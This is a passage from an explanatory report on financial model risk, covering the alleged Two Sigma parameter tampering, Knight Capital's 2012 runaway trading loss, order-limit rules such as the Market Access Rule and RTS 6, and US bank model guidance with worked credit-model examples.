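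Lenders can also reconcile their records with the bureau's. The bureau or lender has to recalculate a sample of scores from the underlying files with separate software, then compare the results with the scores the lender used. Checking only that the lender received the number Equifax sent would not have caught the error, because both companies would have held the same wrong score. A lender that buys only the finished score cannot recalculate it alone, so it would need the bureau to agree to the check in their contract.

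## Unauthorised changes to trading models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that uses statistical models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. US authorities allege that one of its researchers, Jian Wu, secretly altered at least 14 of those models between November 2021 and August 2023. The alleged changes were deliberate and affected the models themselves, whereas the coding mistake at Equifax gave sound models the wrong inputs.

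### The settlement and the cases against Wu

In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, announced a settlement with two of the Two Sigma companies (SEC, 2025). It had charged them with failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in their models, and with related compliance and supervision failures. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, which included that an employee had made unauthorised changes. Wu was not a party to the settlement, so it does not prove anything against him.

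The authorities brought two cases against Wu himself on 11 September 2025. In the civil case, the SEC wants him to give up his gains with interest, pay a penalty and accept a ban from the investment advice industry (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, SEC, 2025). In the criminal case, prosecutors brought three charges, for securities fraud, money laundering and wire fraud, and a conviction on any one of them could mean up to 20 years in prison (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). They also want to seize his Manhattan apartment (*UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud*, West Side Spirit, 2025).

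Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an arrest, trial or judgment in either case. A federal criminal trial cannot begin without the defendant, so the criminal case may remain open for years. If Wu never responds to the SEC's case, the SEC could win by default without a court hearing his side. As Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* pointed out when the cases began, the allegations are unproven and Wu is presumed innocent of the criminal charges.

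Wu had already denied responsibility for the clients' losses. In a December 2023 court filing, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He also said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval.

The SEC's findings against the firm support Wu's complaint about weak controls. They don't settle whether he changed the models to mislead his employer, and weak controls would not excuse him if he did. If his claim about common practice is true, other models may also have differed from the versions that Two Sigma had approved.

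### From the first warning to the charges

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 or earlier | Staff identify the weakness | SEC finding against the firm |
| November 2021 | Wu begins changing models without permission | Allegation |
| 2023 | Staff notice that Wu's models are more closely correlated with other models than expected, and the firm investigates | Authorities' account |
| 2023 | Wu makes further changes to hide the earlier ones | Allegation |
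| August 2023 | Two Sigma addresses the weakness | SEC finding against the firm |
| October 2023 | Two Sigma tells investors that an employee caused client losses of about $170 million | Firm's statement |
| 2024 | Two Sigma fires Wu | Prosecutors' account |
| January 2025 | Two Sigma settles with the SEC | Public record |
| September 2025 | The SEC sues Wu and prosecutors charge him | Public record |

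Two Sigma therefore took more than four years to deal with a problem its own staff had identified. The alleged changes began about 32 months after the first date in the table. If the firm had closed off the database within two years, nobody could have used it to make those changes.

Wu blamed the poor controls partly on a dispute between Two Sigma's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. ThinkAdvisor reported that the firm disclosed in March 2023 that their disagreements were affecting employees' ability to do important research and engineering work. The dispute may have contributed to the delay, but Wu had an interest in blaming the firm's management.

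### Parameters outside the approval process

A trading model consists of code, which sets out a calculation, and parameters, which are the numbers used in it, such as the weight given to a company's recent profits. Changing a parameter can alter the model's forecasts as much as rewriting its code.

Two Sigma approved models before using them to trade. But some approved models read their parameters from a database, and staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to it, according to ThinkAdvisor. Someone with that access could change a parameter after approval, which would change the model's forecasts but not its name, code or approval record.

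Poisoned training data can also change a model's behaviour without changing its code, but an attacker has to influence what the model learns. Someone who can edit the parameters can change the behaviour directly and choose the size of the change.

### How the changes made forecasts less independent

An investment firm with many models wants each new one to predict something the others don't. The SEC alleges that Wu presented his models' forecasts as unique, although his changes had made the models effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

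One way to keep a new model independent is to subtract what existing models already predict. In this simplified, invented example, the parameter *k* controls how much the software subtracts:

new model's output = raw forecast − *k* × existing forecast

Suppose the existing models forecast that a share will rise by 0.8%, and the new model's raw forecast is 1.0%. The firm adds the new model's output to the existing forecast to decide how much to buy.

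| | Approved setting, *k* = 1 | Altered setting, *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forecast | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| New model's output | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Combined forecast | 1.0% | 1.8% |

With the altered setting, the firm counts the same prediction twice. If it buys in proportion to the combined forecast, it buys 80% more shares than it intended. If the share price then rises by 1.0%, the new model seems to have predicted the whole rise, although it added only 0.2 percentage points to the firm's existing forecast.

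Duplicate forecasts also make a portfolio riskier than it looks. Suppose a firm puts $100 million behind each of three models, and each investment typically gains or loses $1 million a day. If the three are independent, their gains and losses partly cancel out, and the typical daily movement of the total is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about $1.7 million. If the second model copies the first, the firm has $200 million behind one forecast. The typical movement is then √(2² + 1²), or about $2.2 million, which is 29% more than the firm expects.

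This kind of error can make money as well as lose it, because a doubled position earns more when the forecast is right. By the SEC's account, Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. Some clients lost at least $165 million as a result, while other funds and accounts together did more than $400 million better than they otherwise would have. An adviser owes a duty to each client, so it cannot make up for one client's loss with another's profit.

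Two Sigma repaid the $165 million voluntarily during the SEC's investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, so the episode cost it at least $255 million. The penalties also covered a breach of the SEC's whistleblower protection rule.

Wu's pay rose from $2.8 million in 2021 to about $23 million in 2022, which prosecutors attribute to the scheme. Stempel reported for Reuters that Two Sigma had cancelled $8 million of Wu's performance grants for the two years but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses. It is sensible to reward researchers for models that add something new, but doing so gives them a reason to exaggerate how much their models add. A firm that pays this way should not let researchers edit the numbers that determine the result.

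### Why validation before use did not help

Validation tests a model as it exists on the day of the test. A validator could have checked every calculation in one of these models and correctly approved it, but that would not have shown how the model would behave after someone changed its parameters. More thorough testing before release would not have helped, because the tested version was no longer the one in use.

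Prosecutors also allege that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. Protecting the parameters would not fix this. The remedy is to have someone else choose the test data and keep it from the developer until the model is finished.

### Controls that would have protected the parameters

The most direct safeguard is separation of duties, where no one person can both propose a change and put it into use. A researcher could read the live parameters and propose new ones, but only a release system could write to the database, and only after a second person had approved the change. This control slows down legitimate improvements, and it can fail if a busy reviewer approves changes without understanding them, if two people collude, or if a database administrator is able to bypass the release system.

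Version control stores every version of a model's parameters, along with who changed them, when and why. It does not prevent a bad change, but it lets the firm restore the previous version and work out what the change cost. To calculate clients' losses, the firm has to estimate what trades the approved model would have made, which is much harder if someone has overwritten its parameters.

Digital signatures can stop a trading system from using parameters that nobody approved:

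1. After the review, software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the model's code and parameters together. Changing a single digit produces a different hash.
2. The approver uses a secret key to sign the hash.
3. Each time the trading system loads the parameters, it recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature.
4. If the two do not match, the system refuses the new parameters and alerts someone outside the research team.

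In the example above, changing *k* from 1 to 0 would make the check fail immediately. Researchers must not have access to the secret key or be able to edit the checking software. A signature shows only that someone approved the numbers, not that they are sensible.

Some models retrain every night, so a person cannot review each new set of parameters. The firm can instead approve the training procedure and set limits on how far each parameter may move. The release system signs any set that the approved procedure produces within those limits. A setting that keeps forecasts independent rarely needs to change overnight, so the firm can require a person to approve any change to it.

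A log of changes is useful only if somebody reads it, and that person should not be someone who makes the changes. The simplest check, which requires no understanding of the models, is to match the log against the approvals. If the database records 40 changes in a month and the firm approved 37, someone has to explain the other three. Researchers must also be unable to edit the log, particularly since Wu allegedly made further changes to conceal the first ones. A reliable log can protect an innocent employee too, and it would have shown whether unapproved changes were as common as Wu claimed.

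Finally, the firm can keep a copy of the approved model where researchers cannot alter it, give the copy and the running model the same market data, and compare their forecasts. The forecasts should match except for rounding. This check would detect an altered parameter on the first day it affected a forecast, and would also detect some faulty software releases.

Two Sigma's staff noticed the problem indirectly, from the correlation between Wu's models and others. Checking correlations is useful because it can detect a loss of independence from any cause, including an approved change with an unexpected effect. But it requires enough forecasts to establish a pattern, and correlations can also rise because markets have changed. If the allegations are right, more than a year passed between the first change and the discovery.

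Once a firm suspects tampering, it should block further changes and save a copy of the current parameters as evidence before it restores the approved ones. Restoring them can cause large trades. In the example, the combined forecast would fall from 1.8% to 1.0%, and the system would try to sell 44% of its holding. The firm may need to sell gradually to avoid pushing down the price.

### The duty to act on a known weakness

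The SEC charged Two Sigma with breaching its fiduciary duty, an investment adviser's legal duty to act in its clients' interests and with reasonable care. The SEC based the charge on the firm's failure to reasonably address a weakness it knew could harm clients. No rule required the firm to sign its parameters or restrict a particular database.

The word "reasonably" leaves room for judgment, so an adviser does not have to prevent every act of sabotage. A firm that had just learned of the weakness would have been in a much stronger position than Two Sigma. The case implies that once staff report a serious weakness, an adviser has to assess it, give someone responsibility for it and fix it as quickly as the risk warrants. If a full repair will take years, the adviser should reduce the risk in the meantime. Two Sigma could have removed write access from most employees long before it had a complete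 system for approving changes.

Such a duty could discourage firms from looking for problems, since managers may not want anyone to write a warning that can later become evidence against the firm. But a rule that excused firms without written warnings would reward them for not looking. The SEC also charged Two Sigma over years of inaction, and a firm that fixes problems promptly has much less to fear from its records.

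Two Sigma also violated whistleblower protections by requiring departing employees to state in their separation agreements that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. An employee whose internal warnings had achieved nothing might reasonably have wanted to contact the SEC, and this requirement could have discouraged them.

The settlement does not establish how serious a weakness must be before another firm has to act, or how quickly the firm must do so. No court examined the SEC's reasoning, because Two Sigma settled. Firms do know that repaying clients in full may not be enough to avoid a large penalty.

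## Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss and the rules on stopping algorithms

Knight Capital was a large American broker whose order software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. On 1 August 2012, a faulty release of that software cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Speed matters more here than at Two Sigma, where the alleged changes went unnoticed for more than a year. The case is relevant to machine learning because a limit on a program's orders works the same way however the program reaches its decisions, and securities regulators have worked out such limits in great detail.

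### How the software failed

The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes the failure step by step. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, SMARS, took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

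In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its programmers meant to replace Power Peg with the new code, and they reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight released the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

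At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, the eighth server began to trade without stopping. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the server bought 100 at a time, it should have stopped after five purchases, but it made thousands more. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

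Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Reverting a bad release is often sensible, but incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so all eight servers now ran Power Peg.

| | |
|---|---|
| Duration | About 45 minutes |
| Customer orders involved | 212 |
| Trades | 4 million, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks |
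| Unwanted positions | About $3.5 billion of shares bought in 80 stocks, and $3.15 billion sold short (sold without owning them) in 74 |
| Loss | More than $460 million |
| SEC penalty | $12 million |

Knight traded an average of about 1.9 million shares for each of those small customer orders. The trades moved prices, so other investors also gained or lost. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

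### The US Market Access Rule

The SEC had already written a rule against this kind of failure. It adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's loss. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that reject an order before it enters the market if:

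- it would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit
- its price or size is outside suitable limits, either alone or combined with other orders over a short period
- it appears to duplicate another order.

The broker must keep its financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker cannot raise their own limit. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that even a sister company of the broker may not adjust the controls. The rule lets each broker choose its own dollar limits, but the broker should be able to show why it chose them and how they meaningfully restrict its losses.

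Knight had some limits but had not connected them to its order system. For example, positions that it could not match to a customer's order went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped SMARS from trading when the account exceeded it. Senior staff saw the position growing after the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions had come from.

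Knight had missed the problem in its own reviews. Before the rule took effect, its staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that the controls worked and concluded that the firm complied, but they did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send erroneous orders. The rule requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply with it. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC attributed to a drafting error.

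The case was the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, and compliance is still imperfect. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, reported that some firms had set unreasonable capital and credit limits, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* describes an $85,000 fine for missing controls. Until July 2025, TD Securities also allegedly lacked an adequate system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks (warnings that a trader can dismiss).

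### The EU standard for algorithmic trading

The EU's rules cover more stages, from testing an algorithm to shutting it down. They are in a technical standard called RTS 6, which the European Commission adopted as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016). Britain has kept its own version, which is in the FCA Handbook as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

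Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm away from its live systems. Before releasing it, the firm must limit the number of securities the algorithm can trade, the value and number of its orders, and the number of venues it can use. Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice their highest volume of the past six months.

During trading, the firm must monitor its algorithms in real time, and its systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Automatic controls limit the price, value and size of orders and the number of messages the firm sends. An execution throttle automatically disables a system after a preset number of repeated executions, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

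The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets regulator, considers this essential when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades or prevent a faulty program from sending new orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market and managing the positions it leaves behind.

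### Which control would have stopped Knight

| Control | When it would have acted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A second technician checks all eight servers | Before 1 August | No incident |
| Staff receive the "Power Peg disabled" emails as alerts | From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened | No incident, if staff found the fault in time |
| Software compares the shares traded with the customer's order | As soon as the first order was complete | Almost no loss |
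| The $2 million limit blocks further orders | Within seconds of the fault starting | A small loss |
| Staff cancel all orders and disconnect SMARS | When somebody decided to do so | About $10 million saved for each minute gained, on average |
| A maximum size for each order | Probably never, because the average trade was about 100 shares | None |
| Knight's existing limit on order prices | Never, because it did not cover orders received before the market opened | None |

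The best automatic control would have been to compare the orders leaving SMARS with the customer orders entering it, and the SEC criticised Knight for lacking this check. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) now calls for a similar one. When an algorithm splits a large order, firms should apply limits to the original order and each smaller one, and check that the running total of the smaller orders does not exceed the original. ESMA says this is to avoid loops in the algorithm, which is what happened at Knight, although the briefing does not mention the firm.

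The position limit would have been a good second defence. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so it would have reached a $2 million limit in less than a second at that rate. The pace was probably slower at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of the average Knight would have reached the limit in about eight seconds. Its final loss was about 7% of its positions, and the same percentage of $2 million would have been a loss of $140,000. A limit that low might have stopped the system on ordinary days too, but even a $100 million limit would have reduced the loss to about $7 million on the same assumption.

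The limit has to apply to the sum of purchases and short sales. Subtracting one from the other would have made Knight's $6.65 billion of positions look like $350 million.

More testing before release might not have helped. A test system with the new code on every server would have worked, because the fault was that the live servers were not all running the new code. RTS 6 requires someone to review a material change before it goes live, but Knight needed to check afterwards that the change had reached every server.

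### Trading models that learn

Order limits also work for machine learning, because a position limit blocks an excessive order whether a fixed rule or a neural network produced it. In its briefing, ESMA treats trading strategies based on machine learning as algorithmic trading, even though RTS 6 does not specifically address AI. It asks firms to set limits that account for the full range of possible trading signals, including signals from generative AI and from models that learn by trial and error. The briefing is not binding (ESMA, 2026).

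The comparison with a customer's order is harder to apply to a model that sets its own order sizes. A customer's order for 500 shares gives the software a total to check against, but such a model has none, so the firm has to rely on limits on positions, losses and the number of orders. A model can also lose money steadily without breaching any of these limits. According to the authorities, Two Sigma's staff noticed the altered models because of unexpected correlations, not because a limit had blocked an order.

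Learning models are also harder to test. Knight could have found its fault by sending one flagged test order through the eighth server, and the result would have been the same every time. A learning model's behaviour depends on its training data and market conditions, and it can change whenever the firm retrains the model. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after retraining or modifying a machine learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. As with updates to a medical device, a firm can guard against this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested rather than the one just before it.

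British evidence suggests that firms are better at limiting their algorithms than at testing them. The British regulator's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, 2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls to check orders before they reached the market. But some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions, and firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations. The better firms tested their algorithms on past market stress and added new periods of stress as they occurred.

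Ten firms is a small sample, and the FCA relied heavily on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents. It later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, 2025) that it had required attestations from two of the firms to ensure they made progress. The weakness in testing matters more for learning models, because past stress may not show how a model will behave after its next retraining.

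An AI trading agent needs limits on the systems it can access as well as on the orders it places. According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA has told brokers that autonomous agents may require new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access.

### When many firms' models react alike

Limits at individual firms cannot prevent a problem caused by many firms' ordinary orders. Suppose ten firms' models, trained on similar data, respond to the same news by each selling $40 million of one company's shares. Each firm has a $50 million limit, so no control blocks the orders, which total $400 million. If buyers want only $150 million near the current price, the price will fall sharply, and the models may react by selling more.

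Shutting down algorithms could make a fall in prices worse. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning that other investors rely on them to buy and sell. If a falling price triggers loss limits at several of these firms at once, they stop buying as well as selling, which leaves the remaining sellers with fewer buyers.

Regulators have said more about how one firm's mistakes spread than about firms using similar models. In 2014 the SEC's staff warned that one firm's errors can quickly cause further errors across connected markets. In advice on order limits that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, included in its briefing, ESMA recommends that firms measure how their own orders affect prices during the day, where feasible, and adjust their limits accordingly. This could help if each firm's orders are large enough to move the price. But neither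 ESMA in its briefing nor the FCA in its review asks firms to check whether their models would react the same way as their competitors'.

A firm could not answer that question alone, because it cannot see other firms' models. A regulator could give several firms the same simulated market shock and add up the orders their models produce. One reason to expect similar reactions is that firms commonly depend on the same suppliers, as the British AI survey found.

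Market-wide controls suit this problem better than limits at each firm. American exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading in a share after a large price move, whichever firms caused it. The pauses give people time to intervene but do not change how the models will react when trading resumes.

### Why the method transfers poorly to medicine

When a trading firm stops sending orders, it stops adding to its positions, but it must still deal with the ones it holds. Knight was left with $6.65 billion of unwanted shares and short sales. A firm that stops halfway through a pair of offsetting trades may also be exposed to a large price change. These losses are financial, however, and customers can usually trade through another broker.

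A hospital that turns off a deterioration alert has no equivalent safe position, because its patients may keep getting worse without the correct warnings. Clinicians would notice the decline in many of these patients anyway, but the hospital cannot know in advance which ones they would miss.

Limits on activity are also less useful for clinical alerts than for trading. Knight's software did harm by trading too much, so a cap on its positions would have contained the failure. A cap on alerts cannot prevent the harm from a missed warning, and it could block correct ones. Suppose a hospital normally gets 20 alerts a day and automatically blocks any beyond 40. If an outbreak triples the number of very ill patients, the model might correctly raise 60 alerts, and the hospital would lose a third of them. A sudden increase in alerts is therefore a poor reason for an automatic shut-off.

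The method works better for medical software that acts directly. A drug pump can check each dose against a maximum before giving it, much as a broker checks an order. But stopping the pump completely may be dangerous if the patient depends on the drug. An advice tool such as Penda's is easier to withdraw than a ward alert, because clinical officers still examine every patient and write their own plan before they see its comments.

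A hospital could fall back on an earlier version of the model behind a ward alert. Knight's failed repair shows the risk of doing this, because the old code no longer worked properly with the orders it received. Before relying on an older sepsis model, a hospital should test it with current data, including any laboratory codes or units that have changed since the model was last used.

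## US guidance on bank models and its gap for generative AI

US bank regulators publish guidance on model risk, covering the models that banks use for lending, detecting fraud and measuring risk. The guidance describes good practice but is not binding, unlike the rule requiring brokers to set order limits. It comes from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the agencies replaced 15-year-old guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI.

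### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the original guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on complex models that underestimated the likelihood of simultaneous losses in a severe downturn. Too few independent people had questioned those models, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds.

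The agencies described SR 11-7 as guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. According to the American Banker article, this means supervisors expected banks to comply with it.

The replacement is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. The OCC issued the same text with its Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew three related documents. One of these was the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, so the general guidance now has to cover those models too. The OCC had already begun to relax its approach in 2025, when it told community banks that the old guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

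### Which models matter

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A machine learning model that estimates the risk of default clearly qualifies. The code behind Equifax's wrong credit scores probably would not have qualified on its own, because working out the age of an account is simple date arithmetic. A bank would find such a fault only by checking the data its models receive. The agencies treat that data as part of a model's risk.

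How much work a bank should put into overseeing a model depends mainly on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on the output. Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets has lent $2 billion in personal loans using a machine learning model to decide who gets one. That model is material because of both its purpose and its exposure. A model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch probably is not material, so the bank may only need to list it and watch for signs that it has become more important.

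A model's materiality is separate from its complexity, so a short formula can be material. Even an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it, for instance by applying the personal loan model to small businesses.

The agencies also call for "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get problems corrected. These experts need knowledge, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Standing is easy to neglect, and Two Sigma's staff apparently lacked it. They identified the weakness in the firm's parameter database more than four years before the firm fixed it.

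A bank does not need a separate validation department, because the agencies judge validation by its rigour, not by how the bank is organised. This helps banks with few specialists but makes independence harder to verify, since an examiner can check reporting lines more easily than whether a reviewer felt free to object.

### A credit model before launch

The invented bank first states its model's purpose, which is to estimate the probability that an applicant for a personal loan will fall 90 days behind on payments within 12 months. The developers train the model on two years of past loans. They then test it on loans they held back from those two years (out-of-sample testing) and on loans from the following six months (out-of-time testing).

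Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 in the first test and 0.74 in the second. The second figure is the better estimate of how the model will perform, because the bank will use it on future applicants. If the samples are large, the drop also suggests that the relationship between the inputs and default has already started to change.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. The agencies divide it into three components: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

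Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design and choice of data make sense. A validator might notice that one of the model's strongest inputs is a flag for customers on a reduced-payment plan. If the bank sets that flag only after a borrower has trouble paying, the model has learned from information it will not have when someone applies. Its test results then overstate its accuracy, for the same reason that antibiotic orders inflated the results of Epic's first sepsis model.

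A model made of hundreds of small decision trees has no simple theory for a validator to check. The agencies accept other evidence, such as measures of how much each input affects the result or a comparison with another model. If the bank's old scoring formula has an AUROC of 0.73 on the same later loans, an improvement of 0.01 may not justify a model that is much harder to explain to refused applicants.

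Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes. The bank sets its own performance thresholds, so the validator has to question the thresholds as well as the results. For example, a bank that accepts default rates of up to twice the prediction will rarely find anything wrong.

If the bank urgently needs the model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, the bank could cap loans at $5,000 until the validator has finished.

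### The population stability index

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Lenders often start with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the mix of scores has moved since they built the model. The bank groups applicants into score bands and calculates:

PSI = sum over all bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that when the bank built the model, 50% of applicants had high scores, 30% had medium scores and 20% had low scores. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

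| Score band | Share then | Share now | Difference | ln(now / then) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher is a major shift. SR 26-2 does not mention the index or any threshold for it. The bank's PSI of about 0.06 counts as little change. But if the bank refuses everyone in the low band, its refusals have risen from 20% to 30% of applicants. A manager who looked only at the index would miss this change, which matters a good deal to customers.

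The bank can calculate the index as soon as applications arrive, but the index does not identify the cause of a shift. More people may have low scores because of a recession, an advertising campaign that attracted younger borrowers, or a data supplier that has started sending blank income fields. Calculating the index for each input separately can help locate the source. The direction of the change does not affect the result. The index would also have been 0.063 if the shares had moved from 40/30/30 to 50/30/20.

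A small fault can leave the PSI almost unchanged. Suppose a coding error like Equifax's pushes 2% of applicants from the high band to the middle one and 1% from the middle to the low one. The shares become 48%, 31% and 21%, and the PSI is only about 0.002, although three applicants in every 100 are in the wrong band. For small lenders, the PSI can rise even when nothing is wrong. With three bands and only 30 applications a month, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.07.

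The index also doesn't measure repayment. If unemployment rises after people take out their loans, defaults may double while the mix of new applicants, and therefore the PSI, stays the same.

### Late defaults and missing outcomes

The bank has to wait to find out whether the predictions are right. Its model predicts default within 12 months, so a loan's outcome isn't complete until the loan is a year old. Suppose 10,000 people apply over a year, in the new 40/30/30 mix, and everyone the bank approves takes the loan. The bank can't complete the last column of this table until two years after the first application.

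| Score band | Applicants | Decision | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,000 | Approve | 1% | 40 | 44 |
| Middle | 3,000 | Approve | 4% | 120 | 168 |
| Low | 3,000 | Refuse | 12% | None, because no loans | Unknown |

Defaults in the high band are close to the prediction, but the middle band had 48 more than predicted among 3,000 loans, which chance would almost never produce. The true default rate in the middle band is closer to 5.6% than to the predicted 4%, so the bank has charged those borrowers too little interest. The model still ranks the two groups correctly, so its AUROC might not have revealed the error.

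The bank can get an earlier signal by counting borrowers who are 30 days late after three months and comparing them with earlier borrowers at the same stage. Some late payers recover and some borrowers default without missing an early payment, so the comparison can serve only as a warning. It could still spare the bank a year of mispriced loans.

The bank can never complete the bottom row, because a person who never received a loan cannot default on it. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 refused applicants are recent immigrants with short American credit histories, and only 3% of them would have defaulted. The bank has turned away 582 people who would have repaid, and even a careful validator will not find this mistake through outcomes analysis.

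Retraining on approved loans can make matters worse. Applicants with a recent missed payment usually get a loan only if something else about them is strong, such as a high income. A new model trained on those borrowers may learn that missed payments hardly matter, and the bank would then lend to people with missed payments and ordinary incomes.

Lenders can partly remedy this by buying credit bureau data to see how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although those who found a loan elsewhere may have been safer than those who did not. They can also extrapolate from the approved applicants with the lowest scores, which works only if the pattern continues below the cut-off.

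The most direct method is to approve a small random sample of people whom the model would refuse. If the bank approved 200 people from the low band, it should expect about 24 defaults if the model was right and about 10 if their real default rate was only 5%. That difference is large enough to show that the model is too harsh. At a loss of $6,000 per default, 24 defaults would cost $144,000 before any interest from the other borrowers. Some borrowers would also be worse off than if the bank had refused them, so the sample and the loans should be small. A hospital that withholds some sepsis alerts at random faces a similar choice between learning about its model and acting on it.

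### Inventories and suppliers' models

The agencies describe an inventory of models as common industry practice. For the loan model, it might record the owner, purpose, current version, known limits and sources of data. When Equifax told lenders about its wrong scores in 2022, a bank with a good inventory could quickly have listed every model that used them. An inventory also helps with aggregate risk, the danger that several models fail together because they share data, assumptions or methods. For example, it might show that five seemingly separate models all rely on one bureau's score.

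Banks buy many of their models, and suppliers may keep the code, data and method secret. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still describes validating these products as an important part of managing model risk. Under the guidance, banks should understand how the supplier designed the model and what data the supplier used, and keep checking the model's results.

A bank can do the second part without seeing any code, because it knows which of its own borrowers defaulted. Judging the design is much harder if the supplier will not describe it. In the British survey, most firms relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about the systems they had bought, so many firms seem to do less than this part of the guidance recommends.

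### No supervisory criticism and no generative AI

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism refers to the findings that examiners use to make a bank correct a problem. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

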